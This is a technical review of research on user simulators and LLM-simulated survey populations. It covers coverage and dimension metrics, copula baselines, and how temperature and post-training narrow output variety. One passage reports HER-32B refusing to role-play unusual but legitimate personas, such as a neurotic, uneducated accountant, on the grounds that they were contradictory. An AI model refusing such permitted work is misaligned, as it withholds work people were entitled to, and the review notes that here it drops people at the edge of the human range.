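Chatbots increasingly work as agents that build things such as apps, games and designs, and their users inspect the results while the work is in progress. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures, each with a maximum score of 100, for comparing populations of such users.

- **Dialogue acts.** A language model labels each message after the first, for example as reporting a bug or adding a task. The score is the overlap between the two distributions, 100 × the sum of min(P, Q). All three simulators in the invented example would score 51, because overlap ignores how the misplaced share is distributed.
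- **Interaction.** This compares words per message, messages per session, word variety, and the shares of messages that contain a question or code. For each, the smaller average is divided by the larger, so simulated users who write twice as much as people score 50 on length.
- **Reaction to errors.** Among clearly positive or negative replies, the researchers compute how much more often users respond negatively after an agent's error than at other times. The score is 100 × (1 − half the gap between the real and simulated differences). If real users responded negatively 70% of the time after errors and 30% otherwise, simulated users who ignored errors completely would still score 80.
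- **Source of information.** This compares the odds that a key piece of information came from the user and not the agent. If real users supplied half of it and simulated users 60%, the odds would be 1 and 1.5, for a score of 67.

Zhou and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulators' averages across the four scores ranged from 72 to 87, and one based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest. One based on GPT-5.6 Terra scored 73, and its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages did. In one session, a real user complained that a video game overlay was "just like not updating", while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to fix.

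These four scores reveal little about differences between users, because they pool everyone's messages or compare averages. A population of identical users could score 100 on all four if each user behaved like the human average. The clusters used by Mehri and colleagues would show this lack of variation, because all the users would fall into one or a few of them.

Even when averages match, simulated and real users can differ in other ways. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt shifted such summary statistics, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. Its AUC, the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of one real and one simulated session, was at least 0.85 for every prompt.

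Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke a user simulator in ten different ways to see whether their measures would detect the faults. When they told all the simulated users to approve faulty work, the dialogue-act score separated that population perfectly from the normal one. When only half or fewer of the users had this fault, none of the four measures did better than chance. The measures also failed to detect simulated users who stopped too early. The normal simulator talked for longer than real people, so cutting its sessions short brought their length and mix of dialogue acts closer to the human figures and improved those scores.

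## Testing whether a simulated population covers the human range

A simulated population can match people on every trait separately and still leave out many kinds of people. Suppose half of human speakers are talkative and half are quiet, and each half contains as many warm speakers as curt ones. If half the simulated speakers are talkative and warm and the other half are quiet and curt, the shares for each trait are right, but testing a chatbot on them would never include a quiet, warm user. To detect such gaps, researchers treat each speaker as a point whose coordinates are the speaker's answers or language features, and compare the simulated points with the human ones.

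A person's answers to 44 questions form a point in 44-dimensional space. For conversation, the coordinates could be words per turn, formality and the share of emotion words. The researcher should first divide each feature by its standard deviation among human speakers, because otherwise a difference of ten words per turn would outweigh any difference in formality.

### Coverage, clumps and dimensions

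In a hypothetical example, nine human speakers are plotted on a square grid, with one trait on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical. They fill a three-by-three block of grid points, so each speaker's nearest neighbour is one square away.

Nearest-neighbour coverage starts with a circle around each human, just large enough to reach that person's k-th nearest human neighbour.

coverage = humans with at least one simulated speaker inside their circle / all humans

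With k = 1, every circle has a radius of one square. Three simulated speakers on the crossings of the middle row cover all nine people, even though the three don't differ on the vertical trait. A single speaker in the centre covers five. Surplus speakers also don't affect coverage, so adding a thousand who resemble no human would not lower it.

The Hopkins statistic, H, detects clumps of simulated speakers. The researcher picks random points in the region the speakers occupy and measures the distance from each point to the nearest speaker, then picks random speakers and measures the distance from each to the nearest other speaker.

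H = sum of distances from places / (sum of distances from places + sum of distances from speakers)

If the speakers are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If they stand in tight clumps, each speaker has close neighbours but most random places are far from everyone, so H approaches 1. If they stand at every crossing of a large square grid, each speaker is 1 square from the nearest other speaker and a random place is on average 0.38 squares from the nearest speaker, so H is 0.38/1.38, or about 0.28.

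Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions speakers vary in, from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to a speaker's k nearest neighbours, then

local dimension = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k) for i from 1 to k − 1)

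The last two measures don't use the human speakers, and neither depends on how far apart the simulated speakers are, so shrinking every difference among them to a tenth would leave both unchanged. Noise also raises the dimension, because speakers who answer every question at random vary in as many directions as there are questions.

### Eight models on a personality test

Xiao and colleagues applied all three measures to the Big Five Inventory, in which people rate 44 statements about themselves from 1 to 5. The ratings give scores on five traits, such as agreeableness. To make the personas, they drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each trait. They removed 856 contradictory combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, leaving 1,144. The human reference was 2,058 Americans who had taken the same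 test.

In the table, "fidelity" is the rank correlation between the trait level in the persona prompt and the trait score on the test. The "trait gap" is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the high and low personas divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

| | Coverage | Hopkins | Local dimension | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
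| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, but its speakers varied in only about half as many directions as people did. By the doubling rule, a circle twice as wide would contain about 160 times as many Qwen3-4B speakers but about 22,000 times as many humans. Seven of the eight models had dimensions between 4.6 and 7.3, and all seven formed more clumps than people did. Both results would follow if the models' answers depended on little more than the levels of the five traits. Because each trait has three levels,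 the speakers would then fall into at most 3⁵, or 243, clumps and vary in about five directions.

The measures have to be read together. MiniMax-M2-Her, for example, had a Hopkins statistic close to the human one and the highest dimension, yet it covered only 6% of the people. It used the five answer options almost equally often, and its answers followed the assigned traits only weakly, so much of its variety may be close to random answering. CoSER-Llama-8B had the opposite problem, choosing the middle option 83.7% of the time.

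Human coverage of 1.00 is not a realistic target, because even a second sample of 1,144 people from the same population would miss some of the circles defined by the first sample by chance. The expected share missed is about (2,058/3,202)^k, which is 11% for k = 5 and 27% for k = 3. Qwen3-4B's coverage of 0.80 may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it appears. The human dimension is a firmer standard, and no model with a lower dimension came close to it.

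Creating more personas would not close the gap. When Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas in steps from 50 to 1,100, the models gained little coverage or dimension. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning also left its coverage at 0.64.

### Following the persona too closely

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6. At a gap of 6, two bell curves of equal width overlap by only 0.3%, so hardly any "low" persona scores as high as any "high" one. This separation raises a rank correlation, because pushing the groups to opposite ends of the scale keeps them in the right order. The survey studies showed the same over-determination with political views.

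Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences between groups of people, which usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5 on personality tests. That standard is too strict because studies of such differences typically sort people by something other than the trait, such as sex, whereas the personas were sorted by the trait itself. If people's scores follow a bell curve, sorting them into thirds by those scores gives a gap of about 4.1 between the top and bottom thirds. Sorting them by an earlier test that correlates 0.8 with the new one gives a gap of about 2.4. The gaps of 7.7 to 13.7 are still far too large, but the 4.2 for Qwen3-4B is a much milder exaggeration than a comparison with 0.5 implies.

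Fidelity trades off against realistic trait gaps, but not against coverage. Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity and the second-best coverage. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest fidelity, and its population was the furthest from people.

### Moral judgments and self-introductions

The same personas judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale. The order of the models changed completely from the personality test. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clumped on that test, had the highest dimension (45.3), while Qwen3-4B had the lowest (15.1) and gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 dilemmas. There were no human answers for comparison, so these results don't show which model was more realistic. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's judgments, perhaps because the prompt included an instruction to judge as an impartial observer.

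Of the tests, the self-introductions come closest to unconstrained speech. Each persona was prompted to describe its background, values and view of the world in at least a few paragraphs, as if to someone it had just met. Xiao and colleagues searched the introductions for keywords that revealed five of the assigned attributes. On average across the models, 89% of the introductions revealed the persona's gender, 86% its country, 57% its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class.

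They conclude that a society built this way would look mixed in gender and nationality but show no sign of social class. The keyword lists make the first part of that conclusion doubtful. The list for men includes "he" followed by a space, which also occurs at the end of "the". If the program searched for that string anywhere in the text, nearly every introduction by a male persona would count as mentioning gender. The low figure for class is more reliable, since ambiguous keywords could only have raised it. But a speaker can also convey class through a job or a neighbourhood. And people seldom mention their social class to someone they have just met, so leaving it out may be humanlike.

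MiniMax-M2-Her and HER-32B had the highest dimensions on this task, 26.5 and 25.5, but also the lowest intraclass correlations, 0.17 and 0.22, compared with 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. Their extra dimensions may come mostly from chance. Xiao and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each persona's three introductions before computing the dimension, but three texts are too few to remove the noise. If embeddings are as noisy as the language features, chance would still account for about three fifths of the variance between MiniMax-M2-Her's persona averages.

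Some models varied their wording but kept the same structure. Llama-3.1-8B's introductions followed the same eleven steps whatever the persona, from a greeting through family, work, hobbies and religion to a closing line. Only 2.9% of them shared the most common pattern for the first sentence, so a check of openings alone would have missed the template. MiniMax-M2-Her often acted out a scene instead of introducing itself, such as one in which the speaker "glances up briefly, then returns to counting seedlings".

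HER-32B also refused to play some personas. It rejected one profile as contradictory because the accountant had no education and was both neurotic and disagreeable. Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept unusual personalities in the set, since some real accountants are neurotic and disagreeable. If a model refuses such profiles, the simulated population loses people at the edge of the human range.

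### Personas that do not match the reference

The personas came from several countries, but the human reference came only from the United States. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because the whole world would be harder to cover. But the mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. The personas combine attributes at random, whereas real people's traits and circumstances are correlated. Even a perfect simulation of these 1,144 personas could therefore miss Americans whom no persona resembled.

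The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants. On a two-dimensional map, the model's answers fell into separate clusters, while the human answers spread evenly. This comparison is better matched, but such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, and the paper gives no coverage figure for this comparison.

Most of the models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There were no base models (models before instruction tuning), so the results cannot show whether the variety was already missing before post-training.

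### How far away the missing people are

Coverage counts a person as missed whether the nearest simulated speaker is just outside the circle or far away. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, keep the distances. For each human they find the nearest simulated respondent, and then take the distance that 95% of the humans fall below. They divide it by the same figure for the distance to the nearest other human:

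respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of human-to-simulated distances / 95th percentile of human-to-human distances

A second human sample of the same size should have a coverage gap of about 1. A gap of 1.27 means that the hardest people to cover are 27% further from their nearest simulated respondent than such people normally are from the nearest other human. The off-support ratio instead uses the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest human. It is above 1 if some simulated respondents are unlike anyone in the human sample. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated population has contracted towards typical people.

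Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). They grouped people who shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and compared 100 humans with 100 simulated respondents in each group. The personas therefore matched the people on these attributes, unlike in the personality study. The distance between two respondents was the average difference between their answers, with each question scaled from 0 to 1.

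| | Coverage gap, WVS | Off-support, WVS | Coverage gap, ANES | Off-support, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other humans | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Latent classes | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
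| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

The three rows below the humans show statistical generators that use no language model. "Independent answers" draws each answer at random from the group's real frequencies for that question, ignoring the other answers. All six language models did worse than even this generator. Correcting the models' answer frequencies question by question reduced their gaps to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the WVS, slightly better than independent answers but still worse than the other two generators.

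Some of these results depend on the settings. The prompts contained at most three of the respondent's earlier answers, which makes it hard to keep opinions consistent. Including all the earlier answers reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, and two of the twelve results were then clearly better than independent answers. At the median rather than the 95th percentile, Gemma 4, Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 beat independent answers on the WVS, because contracted populations stay close to typical people and mainly miss unusual ones. But the Gaussian copula did better than every model under every setting that Kumagae and Kaneko tried.

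Larger models helped only partly. On a subset of the WVS groups, GPT-5.4 had a gap of 1.20, compared with 1.27 for its nano version, but its off-support ratio was 0.69 rather than 0.99, so its respondents were more typical. Generating more respondents would not be a practical remedy either. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, whereas independent answers had reached 1.00.

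### Whether the comparison with statistical generators is fair

A Gaussian copula is a recipe for inventing new respondents from the answers of real ones:

1. Record how often people chose each answer to each question.
2. Replace each person's answer with a position on a bell curve, according to its rank. An answer near the bottom of the ranking becomes a low value.
3. Compute the correlations between questions from these values.
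4. For each new respondent, draw one bell-curve value per question, with the same correlations.
5. Turn each value back into an answer. If 30% of people disagreed with a statement, a value in the lowest 30% of the curve becomes "disagree".

The new respondents roughly match the human respondents in their answer frequencies on every question and in the correlations between pairs of questions. The copula uses no information about what the questions mean.

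Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the copula in the table above to the same groups of people they used to judge it, which gave it an obvious advantage. To check this, they fitted it to 100 people and tested it on 100 others from the same group. Its gap on the WVS rose from 1.05 to 1.09, but the language models had gaps of 1.19 to 1.26 in those groups, so the copula's smaller gap does not come from copying the people it was tested on.

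The copula needs a hundred real people's answers to the same questions, which someone who turns to simulated respondents may not have, whereas the language models received only demographic facts. The comparison therefore fairly shows what a modest human sample can achieve, but not which method would do better with equal information.

A second comparison gives a less one-sided result. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work and organizational change. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched those of all 263 people in the survey. The score combined answer frequencies, correlations between questions, the internal consistency of one scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups.

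| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Copula fitted to all 263 people | 0.936 |
| Real answers of the 100 people | 0.886 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.814 |
| Worst language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.586 |

The first copula scores better than the real answers, which shows how much it gains from being fitted to the whole reference. The copula fitted only to other people matches the best language model and scores better than the other 36. This copula also has an advantage, because the 163 people it was fitted to are part of the reference.

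In an October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) removed that advantage by scoring everything against the 100 people alone. The copula then averaged 0.75, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best language model reached 0.84. Because a language model can outscore real people, this score cannot rank the best models against people, at least with samples this small. The models' shortcomings were clearer in the component for matching answer frequencies, where the second human sample scored 0.99 and no language model scored above 0.90.

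The follow-up also tested 11 newer models, including several leading proprietary ones. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and none of the newest releases scored clearly higher. The spread of answers to a typical question was 46% of the human standard deviation for the newer models and 56% for the older ones. All the models ran with minimal reasoning, which may not suit the newer ones.

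The profiles held little information about how people would answer. A regression fitted to the other 163 people predicted each person's answers from the same profile fields, and it improved on the overall answer frequencies by only 1.0%. Most of the differences between these employees therefore came from things the profile did not record. To cover the human range, a model given such a profile has to make up the missing details in realistic combinations, and it will usually be wrong about the particular person.

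A copula can serve as a baseline for a user simulator, but it can't replace one because it can't hold a conversation or answer questions that people haven't been asked. Researchers could measure the CANDOR speakers on a dozen language features, fit a copula to half of the speakers, and compare how well the copula's points and the chatbots' points cover the other half.

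## How temperature and training reduce variety

Simulated speakers miss parts of the human range. Raising the temperature, which makes a language model draw each token more randomly, varies the words but does little to create stable differences between speakers. Training may also have already narrowed the distribution that the model draws from.

### What temperature changes

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

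probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

This is the same as raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/temperature, then rescaling so that they add up to 1. For a choice among three tokens:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the most likely token. A high temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, including unsuitable ones, which at any given point are most of the tens of thousands in the vocabulary. That is why GPT-4 produced nonsense at the temperature where its words were as varied as people's.

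Most of the variation added by a higher temperature is within speakers. Suppose one simulated speaker answers yes to a question 90% of the time at temperature 1, and another does so 60% of the time. At temperature 2, they answer yes 75% and 55% of the time. The total variance of the answers rises from 0.19 to 0.23, but the between-speaker variance falls from 0.023 to 0.010. If both speakers are almost certain to answer yes, a higher temperature can widen the gap between them. For example, rates of 99% and 99.9% might become 91% and 97%. Even then, about 98% of the variance is within speakers.

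Differences that arise by chance during a conversation don't carry over to the next one, which starts from the original prompt. A simulated speaker who happens to mention having a dog may remain a dog owner until the conversation ends, but may not have a dog in the next.

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 on simulated respondents based on Turkish participants in the World Values Survey. The standard deviation of their answers stayed at about half the human figure across this range. Özkan argues that the missing variation is between personas, while raising the temperature only adds variation within each persona's answers.

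### Individual differences in ten small models

Murthy and colleagues designed their colour experiment to separate these two kinds of variation. They tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters each. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to produce replies that people or other models rate highly.

The researchers created simulated subjects either by raising the model's temperature from its default to 1.5 or 2, or by putting different text before the question. This text was a persona, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or such a sentence with its words shuffled. Each simulated subject gave two colours for each of 199 words, as the human participants had done.

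The researchers measured the distance between colours on a scale designed to match how different they look. The internal distance is the distance between a subject's two choices for a word, and the population distance is the average distance between different subjects' choices.

score = average over subjects of |internal distance − population distance| / √2

For example, if each subject's two choices were 20 units apart and different subjects' choices were 42 apart, the score would be 22/√2, or 15.6. Human participants scored 15.82. None of the models reached that, whatever the temperature or prompt. (The colour results leave out two of the ten models, Llama 2 and Tulu 2, which mostly failed to give valid colours.)

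Changing the prompt increased the score more than changing the temperature did, with regression coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093 respectively. Unrelated and scrambled sentences added more variety than personas did. A shuffled sentence about a river or a railway contains no information about a person, so the extra variety can't come from simulating different people.

Under this formula, noise can raise the score. Suppose all subjects chose at random between the same two colours, 60 units apart. Each subject's two choices would be either 0 or 60 apart, and the population distance would be 30, so every subject would contribute 30/√2, or about 21. That is above the human score, even though the subjects are identical. Murthy and colleagues also plotted the internal distances against the population distances. For the models, the two were nearly equal in every setting, as expected if the subjects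 did not differ.

In a second task, people and models judged which of two things was more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The questions covered ten animals and ten American politicians. A clustering model then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, the probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, and only a few without preference training reached the human level. The models also generally showed no more variety for politicians than for animals.

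Two simulated subjects agreed no more often than two people did, which was about half the time. The simulated subjects' answers varied enough, but the subjects did not form groups that understood a word in the same way. Higher temperatures slightly reduced the estimated variety in this task. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, suggest that surprising text and high temperatures make a model less certain about everything, whereas the uncertainty behind human differences is probably specific to a task.

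Preference-trained models were generally less varied in both tasks, although the Gemma pair was an exception at some temperatures. The evidence is limited because only one of the five pairs, Llama 2 and its chat version, involved training on human preferences, and Llama 2 gave too many invalid answers to be included in either task. In the remaining complete pairs, the preferences came from AI systems.

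### How a reward for typical text sharpens a distribution

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example replies, and preference training then uses judgments about which of two replies is better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how preference training could reduce variety even if it worked perfectly.

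A common form of preference training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of reply y, q(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is then the sum over replies of

q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y))]

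The probabilities q(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain, so r(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y)) has to be the same for every reply. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now suppose that raters like good replies but also slightly favour typical ones, so that

r(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

Substituting this into the solution gives

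q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

If several replies are equally good, their relative probabilities depend only on the power, which is above 1 whenever α is positive. For example, if three such replies have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by this total gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most typical reply becomes more likely and the others less likely, even though all three are equally good.

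These are the probabilities in the table for a temperature of 1/3, so a temperature of 3 would restore the original ones if the model chose among whole replies. But it chooses one token at a time. Suppose half of the starting model's replies are "Yes", and the other half begin with "Well" and continue in ten equally likely ways. Cubing the probabilities of whole replies raises the share of "Yes" from 50% to 99%. A temperature of 3 then lowers it only to 82%.

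### Evidence that raters favour typical text

Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed how probable each reply was under a base model. The more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so the results don't reflect only human preferences.

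A typical reply may also be clearer than an unusual one that is just as correct, so raters who prefer it may be rewarding quality. The size of the effect on training is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues estimated α using the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the power would be 1.06 instead of 6.7. The data support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

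Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages of training in Tulu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The model continued poems, and its variety score was 100% minus the mean embedding similarity of the continuations. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 20.8%, and preference training reduced it further to 10.8%. About 70% of the loss therefore occurred before preference training, so a bias in the preference data can't explain most of it.

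### Models before and after post-training

The stage of training at which a model loses variety depends on its training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of post-training. On average over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in Think and 38% in Instruct. Preference training then removed more from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. On three mathematics and coding tasks, preference training slightly increased Think's variety. Think's training examples came from only two other models, which is consistent with its larger early loss.

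Supervised fine-tuning can increase a model's variety as well as reduce it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model can start out either less or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning can bring it closer in both cases. Training for role-play doesn't guarantee variety. On the personality test by Xiao and colleagues, three of the four role-play models covered less of the human sample than any general-purpose model did.

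*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a survey of Americans. In one test, each model answered many times as a survey participant, in its own words, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, each model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution.

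| | Answering as people: base | Post-trained | Stating percentages: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at answering as people, and two of the three post-trained models were better at stating percentages. Even at a temperature of 1.5 in the first test, the post-trained models' replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' replies did.

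Splitting the answers equally among the four options would have given an error of 0.271, about the same as the base models', so low error doesn't always mean a good simulation. But the base models clearly beat the equal split on a measure that takes the order of the options into account. They also reproduced much of the pattern of differences between groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, although these differences were only about 70% as large as in humans, compared with about twice as large in the post-trained models.

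Sharpening could exaggerate the differences between groups or shrink them. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 54. If 90% and 70% agree, it narrows the gap from 20 points to 7, because most people in both groups give the same answer. Suchecki and Florès found both patterns in GPT-5-mini, which exaggerated the differences between profiles on most questions but understated them on political interest. No one has tested whether sharpening was the cause.

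Grief-Albert and colleagues mention that post-training may also give the model one dominant character, a helpful assistant, who then imitates everyone else. They point out that a general loss of randomness would explain their results without any such character. Part of the difference between the two versions of each model may also come from the prompt format, because the base model continued an interview transcript while the post-trained one followed an instruction to simulate a participant.

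The evidence from dialogue also favours base models. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions write a person's next line in conversations from five collections, including Reddit and WildChat. The base models' lines were more varied and closer to what people wrote. The base models also assigned human lines about the same probability as their own, whereas the instruction-tuned versions assigned their own lines a much higher probability than human lines.

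Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of speakers from which the context selects, rather than a set of stable people. "A nurse aged 40" fits a huge number of people, so two conversations that start from this description may involve different nurses, one with children and one without. They do not count this as a model error, since the prompt did not specify which nurse to simulate. To keep the same nurse across conversations, the researcher has to add each new fact to later prompts or start with a long life story. Base models also sometimes go off topic or produce replies that no longer fit what the speaker wanted.

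These comparisons show that post-training reduced variety in many open models, but not which part of post-training was responsible. They also don't show whether the largest commercial models lost as much variety, because their developers don't release the base versions. A bias towards typical text is still a plausible contributor. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on preference data that differed only in how typical the preferred replies were.

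### Describing a population and acting as its members

In July 2026, Özkan compared two ways of getting a distribution of human reactions from an open Qwen model. The first asked the model what share of the Turkish population would choose each possible reaction to a scenario. The second had the model choose one reaction as each of 40 personas based on real survey respondents, then pooled the choices. Özkan used four scenarios and repeated each comparison five times. If post-training had erased what the model learned about human variety, both methods would produce the same narrow result.

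| | One request for the distribution | 40 separate personas |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.464 | 0.770 |
| Share of the most common choice | 36% | 69% |

These entropies correspond to 4.3 and 2.2 equally common choices. With five options, sampling 40 people is expected to lower the measured entropy by only about 0.05.

This comparison of two ways of using a model includes no human answers, so it can't show which was right. On questions from the World Values Survey, which has human answers, neither method gave the right spread. For the three models tested, the standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.56 times the human one with separate personas, and 1.26 to 1.37 times the human one when the model was asked for a distribution. Asking for a distribution matched the shares of answers better overall, but made the population too varied.

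Separate personas can produce the wrong overall distribution even when the model can estimate that distribution accurately. In a test on a past Turkish election, the model was off by only 5 percentage points when asked for the overall distribution of votes, but the personas gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of 42.6%. The profiles lacked the information needed to tell supporters of different parties apart. If every voter seems to have about a 43% chance of supporting the largest party and a smaller chance of supporting any other, the best guess for each voter is the largest party, and making that guess every time gives it all the votes. To reproduce the real result, the model would have to choose other parties 57% of the time.

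A model may also produce a correct distribution because it has memorized it. The election result was public before the model's training ended, so Özkan treats the match as recall. In another test, changing an irrelevant detail of the prompt shifted average opinions by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13-point shift from changing a relevant one. A model that has memorized the national figures may still be unable to predict how they would change in a new situation.

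Zhang and colleagues get more varied text by asking a model for a distribution of replies, a technique they call verbalized sampling. The prompt asks for, for example, five replies with a probability for each, and a program then picks one. When they asked models directly to name an American state, most answers came from a small group of states such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, one Claude model gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text. On the poem task, models kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after preference training when prompted with this technique, but less than a quarter with ordinary prompting.

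They also tried it in conversations where one person asks another to donate to a children's charity. The model played the potential donor, and a program picked each of its lines from several candidates. Its donations were closer to real participants' donations than with ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 did as well as a small model fine-tuned on the human conversations, although its language was still more complex than people's.

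The stated probabilities may add little to these gains. When people rated the variety of generated jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a request for a list of jokes 2.93, and a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did no better overall than asking for all the answers in one list. A model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context, which isn't possible when each speaker is simulated separately.

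### Similar replies within and across models

A developer could also try to add variety by using models from several companies. *Artificial Hivemind*, one of four best papers at NeurIPS 2025, suggests that this may add less than expected. The study used 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a motto for a self-help page, and gives detailed results for 25 models. It did not assign the models personas, so the results concern mode collapse and homogenization.

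When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average embedding similarity of its replies exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." A sampling method designed to allow a temperature of 2 without producing nonsense reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of replies still had a similarity above 0.8. The study does not establish why different models give similar replies, but lists shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible explanations.

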